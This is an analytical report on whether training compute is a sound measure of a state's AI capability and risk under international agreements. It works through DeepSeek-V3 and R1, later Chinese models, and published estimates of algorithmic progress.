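# Algorithmic Efficiency and the Limits of Compute as a Measure of a State's AI Risk

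## How compute is used to measure a state's AI risk

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI set stricter rules for models that use more compute. They rely on compute because governments can count chips, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Such an agreement works only to the extent that compute indicates what each member state's developers can do.

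Suppose a treaty between two states divides its duties (declaring data centres, admitting inspectors, and funding the inspection agency) in proportion to compute. If one state has ten times the compute of the other, it takes on 91% of the duties and the smaller state takes on 9%. But if engineers in the smaller state have better training methods and get three times as much out of every operation, they can build models that the larger state's engineers would need three times the compute to build. Counting that efficiency, the smaller state should carry 23% of the duties. The ten-to-one ratio is realistic, since AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute between about 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

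### FLOP, training compute and chips

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, would execute about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

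Anyone who knows the size of a language model and the length of its training text can estimate its training compute. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

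Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Only active parameters count because many recent models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters to process each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. One A100 at full speed would take about 32,000 weeks to perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so 10,000 of these chips running at a third of their peak speed would take nine or ten weeks.

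The formula covers pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Developers then refine the model in further phases, and there is no agreed standard for whether to count the compute used in these phases. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out. In 2024, the later phases usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but they could improve a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The European Union's AI Act counts the compute from all phases. Whether to count the later phases matters more now than in 2024, because developers have moved much more of their compute into them.

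A state's compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips it holds. These chips differ in make and age, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing power. An A100 runs at roughly a third of the H100's speed and counts as a third of one. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect the speed of large training runs. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data), but a count in H100-equivalents reflects only the difference in processing power.

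A national total also needs a rule for assigning chips to countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assigns supercomputers by physical location, which put about 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. But a supercomputer's owner may be headquartered in another country, and the users who rent it may be in a third.

### Why compute became the proxy

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared compute with the other inputs to AI models: data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, which is almost impossible to control once published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and governments that respect civil liberties can do little to direct it. Compute is easier to measure and control,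 because a chip has a finite capacity and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. A supercomputer with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, so it is hard to overlook.

Very few firms can make the hardware, too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Dutch firm ASML is still the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But the count of chips is far from complete. The research group Epoch AI, whose work they cite, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

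A model's training compute gives a regulator some indication of its capabilities. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, the regularities that researchers found when they trained models of the same design at different sizes. As training compute rises, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) falls along a smooth curve, and lower loss has generally gone with better performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler also see administrative advantages in using compute, since a developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

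They also argue that training compute is hard to game, because with a given design and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. They concede that better algorithms lower the compute a given capability requires, but they regard this as gradual progress across the field, not evasion. That is a fair answer for a regulator worried about a company cheating, but it is less reassuring for a treaty between states, where the question is whether one member has better algorithms than another. A state that cannot buy enough chips has a strong motive to develop them.

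### From compute to capability, and from capability to risk

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. For a treaty, it helps to consider the correlation between compute and capability separately from the one between capability and risk, because the two can weaken for unrelated reasons.

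Compute can be a misleading measure of capability because skills do not always improve as smoothly as loss does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some specialised models, such as those for biology, may be dangerous at a far smaller scale than a general chatbot. Developers also differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of compute.

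Capability can be a poor guide to risk because harm also depends on other factors. Heim and Koessler point to whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well a society can cope. Two states with equally capable models may pose quite different risks if one lets anyone download them and the other allows only monitored access.

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets per unit of training compute through better algorithms or data. It affects the link from compute to capability. Whether a state short of chips is more capable than its compute suggests concerns only that link, and even a perfect answer would not show how dangerous the state's models are in its own hands or anyone else's.

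### Which rules and proposals rely on compute

Domestic law was the first to use compute as a measure, through compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

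Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and finds that most set a threshold in training compute, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The 10^21 figure comes from Miotti's treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), whose main provision bans developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only a single international laboratory be allowed to train above a threshold, and suggests 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes mechanisms, such as licensing and supply-chain controls, that could stop a training run from passing a critical threshold.

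The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a complete agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

The thresholds in these proposals all apply to single training runs. Each state must police the runs on its territory, but its total compute does not affect the threshold. Other work considers measuring states themselves by compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use information about data centres to estimate one another's AI capabilities, and they discuss an international registry of AI chip transfers. Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance* proposes a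 G7-backed body that would gather data on who owns and uses compute within its members' jurisdictions. Either scheme would produce the national totals that a treaty would need to divide duties by each state's share of compute, but neither proposes such a division. The United Nations already divides the cost of its regular budget among members in a similar way, largely according to national income.

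No treaty in force assigns duties by compute in either way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and contains no bright line for the risks of general-purpose models. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) explains that it requires states that ratify it to ensure that AI respects human rights and takes democratic values into account. International proposals on compute remain "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the UN's recent summit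 on AI produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues".

### How efficiency distorts thresholds and shares

To see what better algorithms do to these rules, it helps to put a number on them. The efficiency multiplier, A, is the factor by which one developer's compute goes further than that of a reference developer. If C is the compute the developer actually uses, then its effective compute is

E = A × C

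which is the amount the reference developer would need for the same capability. A developer with a multiplier of 5 who trains a model on 2 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. The multiplier has no meaning without a reference and a test. As Heim and Koessler point out, effective compute is always relative to some measure of performance, such as loss or a benchmark score, and the choice of measure changes the answer.

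A fixed threshold becomes less reliable even if every developer improves at the same pace, because each year a run just below it yields a better model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that for this reason a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were lower than what developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues expect the same of their own threshold, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs over time. Differences between developers make the problem worse. The developer in the example above would stay well under the EU's threshold while training a model as capable as one that the reference developer could train only by reaching it. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that did most to raise this concern, took around 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, less than half the EU's threshold.

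Shares behave differently. A state's share of compute is its own C divided by the sum of every state's C, and its share of effective compute is its own A × C divided by the sum of every state's A × C. If all the multipliers double, the doubling cancels and nobody's share moves. Only differences between states count. The undercount is the amount by which a state's share of compute falls short of its share of effective compute. For the smaller of the two states at the start, with a tenth of the other's compute, it grows quickly with the multiplier:

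| Smaller state's efficiency multiplier | Share of compute | Share of effective compute | Undercount (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 23.1% | 14.0 |
| 5 | 9.1% | 33.3% | 24.2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 40.9 |

At a multiplier of 10, the efficiency advantage exactly offsets the shortage of chips. The table treats each state as one developer that puts all its compute into training. No state does this, and Sastry and colleagues note that most AI compute goes to running finished models. The table also leaves out any change in the larger state's methods. If the smaller state publishes its technique and the larger state adopts it, the multiplier falls back towards 1 and the undercount shrinks, but both states can then more easily stay under a fixed threshold.

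## What DeepSeek-V3 and R1 achieved with how much compute

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. They are the standard example of a developer with few chips coming close to the leaders, and DeepSeek published enough about them for outsiders to check how many operations the training took.

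### The compute behind V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the training of V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pre-training took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 55 days in total.

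DeepSeek gives the chip time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension teaches the model to handle longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions. The $5.576 million figure is chip time converted into dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It does not measure what DeepSeek spent.

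The formula for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Many people doubted at the time that so little compute could produce such a good model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checks the figure against the hardware. If each H800 can perform 1.5 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, the cluster ran at about 23% of its peak speed during pre-training, which is unremarkable. The author sees no evidence that DeepSeek understated its costs. If anything, the reported GPU-hours are high for a model of this design.

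Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, is a good comparison because Meta also published its compute figures. Meta reports 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, puts the run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 used about an eleventh of the GPU-hours and slightly less than an eleventh of the FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored better than the other open models, including Llama.

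The two ratios are nearly equal. Dividing FLOP by chip time gives about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip for both DeepSeek's H800s and Meta's H100s. Training V3 took less chip time because it required fewer operations. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion. The amount of training text was about the same, since Llama's FLOP figure implies roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

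Measured against Meta, DeepSeek's efficiency multiplier was at least 11, enough to offset a tenfold shortage of chips. But Meta is a poor proxy for the United States. The Llama 3 models used an older design, and Epoch AI notes that even the smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and scored well below it. The author's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency. If so, its multiplier against those two companies was below 1.

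### How the techniques save compute

V3 saves operations through its mixture-of-experts design. In 58 of its layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small ones, called experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. For each token, a router scores all 256 and picks the top eight, and the model skips the rest. The model can therefore store what it learns across 671 billion parameters while using only 37 billion for each token.

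In a mixture-of-experts model, if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective to even out the load, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number, which the router adds to that expert's score when it picks the top eight. After every training step, the number drops a little for overloaded experts and rises a little for underused ones. This balancing method was new, but the mixture-of-experts design came from DeepSeek's previous model, V2, which refined coarser versions by other researchers.

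Multi-head latent attention also came from V2. When a language model generates text, it refers back to earlier tokens using a set of numbers it keeps in memory for each one. V3 stores a much shorter, compressed version of each set. This saves memory when people use the model, but it does little to reduce pre-training compute and adds arithmetic during text generation. Epoch AI calculates that beyond about 5,000 tokens of context, referring back takes V3 as much computation as the rest of its work. DeepSeek's experiments on V2 suggested that the method also gives better quality than rival ways of saving memory. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust those experiments, but the quality gain may be part of the reason V3 is so good for its size.

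Multi-token prediction lets a model learn more from the same text. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. V3 has a small extra module that also predicts the token after that, so the model learns from two predictions at each position in the text. Gloeckle and colleagues had proposed multi-token prediction earlier in 2024, using separate modules that predicted in parallel. DeepSeek linked the predictions in a chain and found that benchmark scores improved. Anyone who runs V3 can discard the extra module or use it to generate text faster.

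FP8 training stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles a chip's speed and cuts the memory it needs, but it also increases rounding error. One unusually large number forces the chip to round all the others coarsely, so DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups to limit the effect to one group. The H800 chip also lost precision when it added up long rows of FP8 products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. Low-precision training was an established idea, but DeepSeek describes V3 as the first demonstration of FP8 on a very large model.

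The H800's slow links were a harder problem because DeepSeek spread the experts across 64 chips, so tokens constantly had to travel from one chip to another and back. Epoch AI estimates that the outward trips alone would have taken about 11 days over the slowest links. With the return trips and the backward pass included, communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.

DeepSeek dealt with this in two ways. Its engineers wrote a new schedule called DualPipe, partly based on an earlier one called ZeroBubble. DualPipe feeds batches of text into the chain of chips from both ends, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while the data for another are in transit. The engineers also limited the router to sending each token to at most four servers of eight chips each. The data cross the slow network between servers once, then reach the right chips over links inside the server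 that are about three times as fast. Even so, the chips reached only 23% of their peak speed.

| Technique | What it saves | Lowers the FLOP count? | New in V3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | Yes | Design from V2, new load balancing |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when the model runs | No | From V2 |
| Multi-token prediction | Text needed for a given quality | Only indirectly | Adapted from Gloeckle and colleagues |
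| FP8 training | Chip time and memory | No | First use at this scale, according to DeepSeek |
| DualPipe and limited routing | Time that chips spend waiting | No | Yes |

An inspector counting FLOP would see the saving from mixture-of-experts, because the training run uses fewer operations. The inspector would not see the gains from FP8 training or DualPipe, which let the same chips perform the same number of operations in less time. Those two methods increase what a state can train with a given compute stock, and a tally in H100-equivalents does not reflect that either.

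### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek says the sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation runs, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a design to measure its effect. Epoch AI notes that the sum also excludes staff and administration. It is based on a rental price, so it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. DeepSeek also used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason during post-training, and the 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage presumably leave out the compute used to train the R1-series model. If DeepSeek trained on outputs of Anthropic's Claude, as Anthropic has alleged, the figures also leave out Anthropic's compute.

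The total cost is disputed. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Experiments alone can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. There was a similar dispute over the reported $4.6 million cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Lv (2025), *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, reports that chief executive Yang Zhilin said the number was not official and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost.

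The comparison with Llama still holds, because Meta's 30.8 million GPU-hours also cover only one final run. But the compute a state needs to produce a model like V3 depends on whether it already has the methods. An organisation with 2,048 H800s could probably repeat the run now that DeepSeek has published its methods, but developing them took more chips, or the same chips for longer.

### From V3 to R1

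R1 has the same architecture and size as V3. DeepSeek made it by putting V3's base model, the version that comes out of pre-training, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The first result was an experimental model, R1-Zero. As DeepSeek explains in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them, comparing mathematical answers with the known solution and running code against test cases. Each answer's score depends on how it did against the other 15:

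Advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can shift at each step. DeepSeek had developed this method, group relative policy optimisation, in earlier work as a less computationally demanding alternative to the standard algorithm.

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as it learned, without being shown how, to check and revise its working. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for sticking to one language. It then trained the model on a selection of good answers, including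 some to questions that need no reasoning, and ended with a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of training R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. The company said it spent $294,000 using 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, so headlines that gave $294,000 as the price of R1 left out about 95% of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 GPU-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips. DeepSeek used about 5% more chip time to turn a good chatbot into a rival of the best reasoning model then on sale.

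Epoch AI had estimated in January 2025 that the first round of reinforcement learning cost about $1 million and used about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It had to guess the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work, and assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each. The revised paper reports 32 questions with 16 answers each. Even if all of R1-Zero's answers had run to the maximum length, the model would have written about 0.2 trillion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumed. Yet the published cost is still about a third of the estimate. The chips probably did far less arithmetic per hour than in pre-training, which is plausible for a model that writes long answers one token at a time. GPU-hours can therefore be a misleading guide to FLOP in reinforcement learning.

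The difference hardly affects the total. V3's pre-training and the early estimate for reinforcement learning add up to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI still gave 4 × 10^24 for R1 in April 2026. Using the published cost would lower the total to 3.5 × 10^24 at most.

### How R1 compared with o1

OpenAI's o1 was the leading reasoning model when R1 came out. DeepSeek published scores for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI judged that o1 was probably still the better model overall, since companies tend to publish comparisons that favor them, but that the difference was small. R1 cost customers $2.20 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1. This price difference is weak evidence about compute, because Epoch AI attributes most of it to OpenAI's profit margins.

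Epoch AI gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, which makes R1 look ten times as efficient. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the later training phases took little compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute expected for GPT-4o's scores.

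This method cannot distinguish a large training run from an efficient one. If OpenAI's methods were better than those of the models on the curve, it would overestimate GPT-4o's compute. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the real figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If OpenAI was as far ahead of the curve as DeepSeek was with V2, GPT-4o took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and R1's advantage over o1 shrinks from ten times to about two. The elevenfold gap with Llama is based on published sizes and token counts, but the tenfold gap with o1 depends largely on an assumption about OpenAI's efficiency, so it is poor evidence of how efficient DeepSeek was by comparison.

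### Whether later Chinese models used less compute

DeepSeek kept V3's design for more than a year. R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all used it, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. DeepSeek introduced a new design in April 2026 with a preview of V4, in a large version (Pro) and a small one (Flash). Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The compute figures below were calculated by applying the formula for pre-training to the model sizes and token counts that the developers published, except that K3's token count is an assumption.

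| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
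| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25 |

Flash, the small version of V4, is the best case for the view that Chinese developers need less and less compute. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that Flash's base model beat V3.2's on 17 of 24 benchmarks, though it lost on several coding and mathematics tests. Pre-training Flash took about a quarter less compute than pre-training V3. DeepSeek credits better data, a new architecture and a change of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. Moonshot had already adapted the new optimiser, Muon, for *Kimi K2* (2025).

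DeepSeek also used those gains to train a bigger model. V4-Pro took about three times V3's compute, which by this estimate puts it just short of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That threshold covers every phase of training, so V4-Pro would exceed it if the later phases took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of V3's pre-training compute. V4's most prominent efficiency gains are in running the model. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens.

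Kimi K3 is a larger step up. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives no token count, so the table's range runs from K2's count to V4-Pro's. K3 has more than three times K2's active parameters, so training it took three times K2's compute if it used as many tokens as K2, and seven times if it used as many as V4-Pro. Moonshot also claims a 2.5-fold improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. If that is an efficiency multiplier relative to K2, K3's effective compute is 8 to 17 times K2's, and more of the increase came from extra operations than from better methods.

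Moonshot decided that K3 needed a bigger pre-training run, although it had strong reasons to economise. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open-weight developers have improved quickly in the phases after pre-training while their base models have stayed at around a trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models will grow unless pre-training catches up. After the launch, Moonshot ran short of compute and had to pause new subscriptions.

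DeepSeek used unusually little compute for a Chinese developer. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes four Chinese language models above 10^25 FLOP: ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25, Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25, and two of Zhipu AI's GLM-4 models at 1.2 and 3.6 × 10^25. The last figure is a low-precision estimate. American runs were much larger by then. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month after R1, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times R1's total and nearly 50 times V4-Pro's, although Epoch AI suspects that Grok-3 is inefficient for its size.

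The estimates for V4 and K3 are also less complete than the one for V3, because they cover only pre-training and both companies have since made post-training much more elaborate. V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek now trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists can do. Moonshot trained nine such teacher models for K3, and during training and evaluation it created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual computers in which the model practises tasks.

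## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on less compute than V3 and got a better base model, but a few models from one or two companies are a poor guide to how quickly the whole field improves. Algorithmic progress measures that pace as the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would take 3 × 10^24 in a year and 10^24 in two.

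The rate determines how long a fixed compute threshold keeps a given capability out of reach, and how soon a state with few chips can build what a state with more chips has already built. Nobody knows the rate well. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the published estimates for pre-training, which ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars. Most of these estimates come from one of two methods, which need different data and are prone to different errors.

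### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

In the simpler method, a researcher picks one capability level, such as a benchmark score, and lists the models that have reached it, with their release dates and training compute. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier model, and plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date. The slope of a straight line fitted to those points is the rate of progress at that level.

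The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability fell for models released between 2023 and 2025. In it, Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, used compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of 10 benchmarks. Scher drew a separate trend line for each score level, at five-point intervals. The median fall was 16× a year, and a mean weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60×. Taking earlier studies into account, Scher expected a fall of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

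The method needs a compute estimate for every model and scores for all of them on the same test. Companies often keep their compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each line is based on only a handful of models. At a score of 45, Scher's line is based on six models released over seven months of 2025 and gives a rate of about 30,000× a year. The first of the six is xAI's Grok-3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. That gap came from Anthropic being more efficient than xAI, but it appears in the line as progress by the whole field over time.

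Outliers like Grok-3 do not explain the whole result, since removing both Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered Scher's weighted mean only to 44× and left the median at 16×. Other biases are harder to remove. The method always selects the lowest compute figure, so one underestimate can set the trend. Newer developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks in the index. Recent models also reason at length before they answer, so running them uses up some of the compute saved in training. In Scher's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored the company's Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

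### Fitting a statistical model of compute, capability and date

The other method uses every model in a dataset, including the inefficient ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, assembled about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they needed the publication date, the number of parameters N, the amount of training text D and the model's prediction error on one of three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law:

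Loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

A larger model shrinks the first term and more text shrinks the second. They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, in amounts that grow exponentially with the date:

Effective N = N × e^(n × years)

Effective D = D × e^(d × years)

The fit finds the values of n and d that best explain why later models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, make smaller errors. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. Across about 90 versions of the model, the estimated compute needed for a fixed error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 3× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5×. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

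The weak point is that n and d are assumed to depend only on the date, so in any given year every developer has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university. The error matters because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are.

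If developers with weak methods make up for it with more compute, models with large training runs look little better than models with small ones. The fit then underestimates how much compute helps, attributes the remaining improvement to time, and so overstates algorithmic progress. If instead the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes gains from those methods to compute and understates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when compute and the quality of methods had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5.

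There is some evidence that the estimate is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β, which governs how fast more text reduces the error, is about 0.37. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04 from their historical data. Because they divide by β to calculate the rate of progress, Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that they overstate the growth rate by a factor of about nine. Applied to their whole estimate, that correction would reduce it from nearly 3× a year to about 1.1×. But they attribute the gap in β to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill accepts that the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho himself called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

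The assumption gives every developer the same efficiency multiplier in any given year, which is a bigger problem for comparing states than a biased average. Even a perfectly accurate yearly rate from this method would give no information on whether Chinese developers get more out of each operation than American ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relaxed the assumption. They put many benchmarks on one scale and modelled a model's capability as

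Capability = k × log(training compute) + q

where q is the quality of that particular model's methods. Progress is the rise in q over time. To find k, which gives the value of extra compute, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share roughly the same methods. But this left them with only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the result is very sensitive to k. They also tried the line-fitting method as a check and got anything from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered those figures unreliable.

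### How far apart the estimates are

Prices can be used to estimate efficiency gains when training compute is secret. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) uses what companies charged to run language models between April 2024 and November 2025 to calculate the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. For the cheapest models at each performance level, that cost fell by 5× to 10× a year. Among open-weight models, whose prices competition keeps close to cost, the efficiency gain was about 3× a year after adjusting for falling chip prices.

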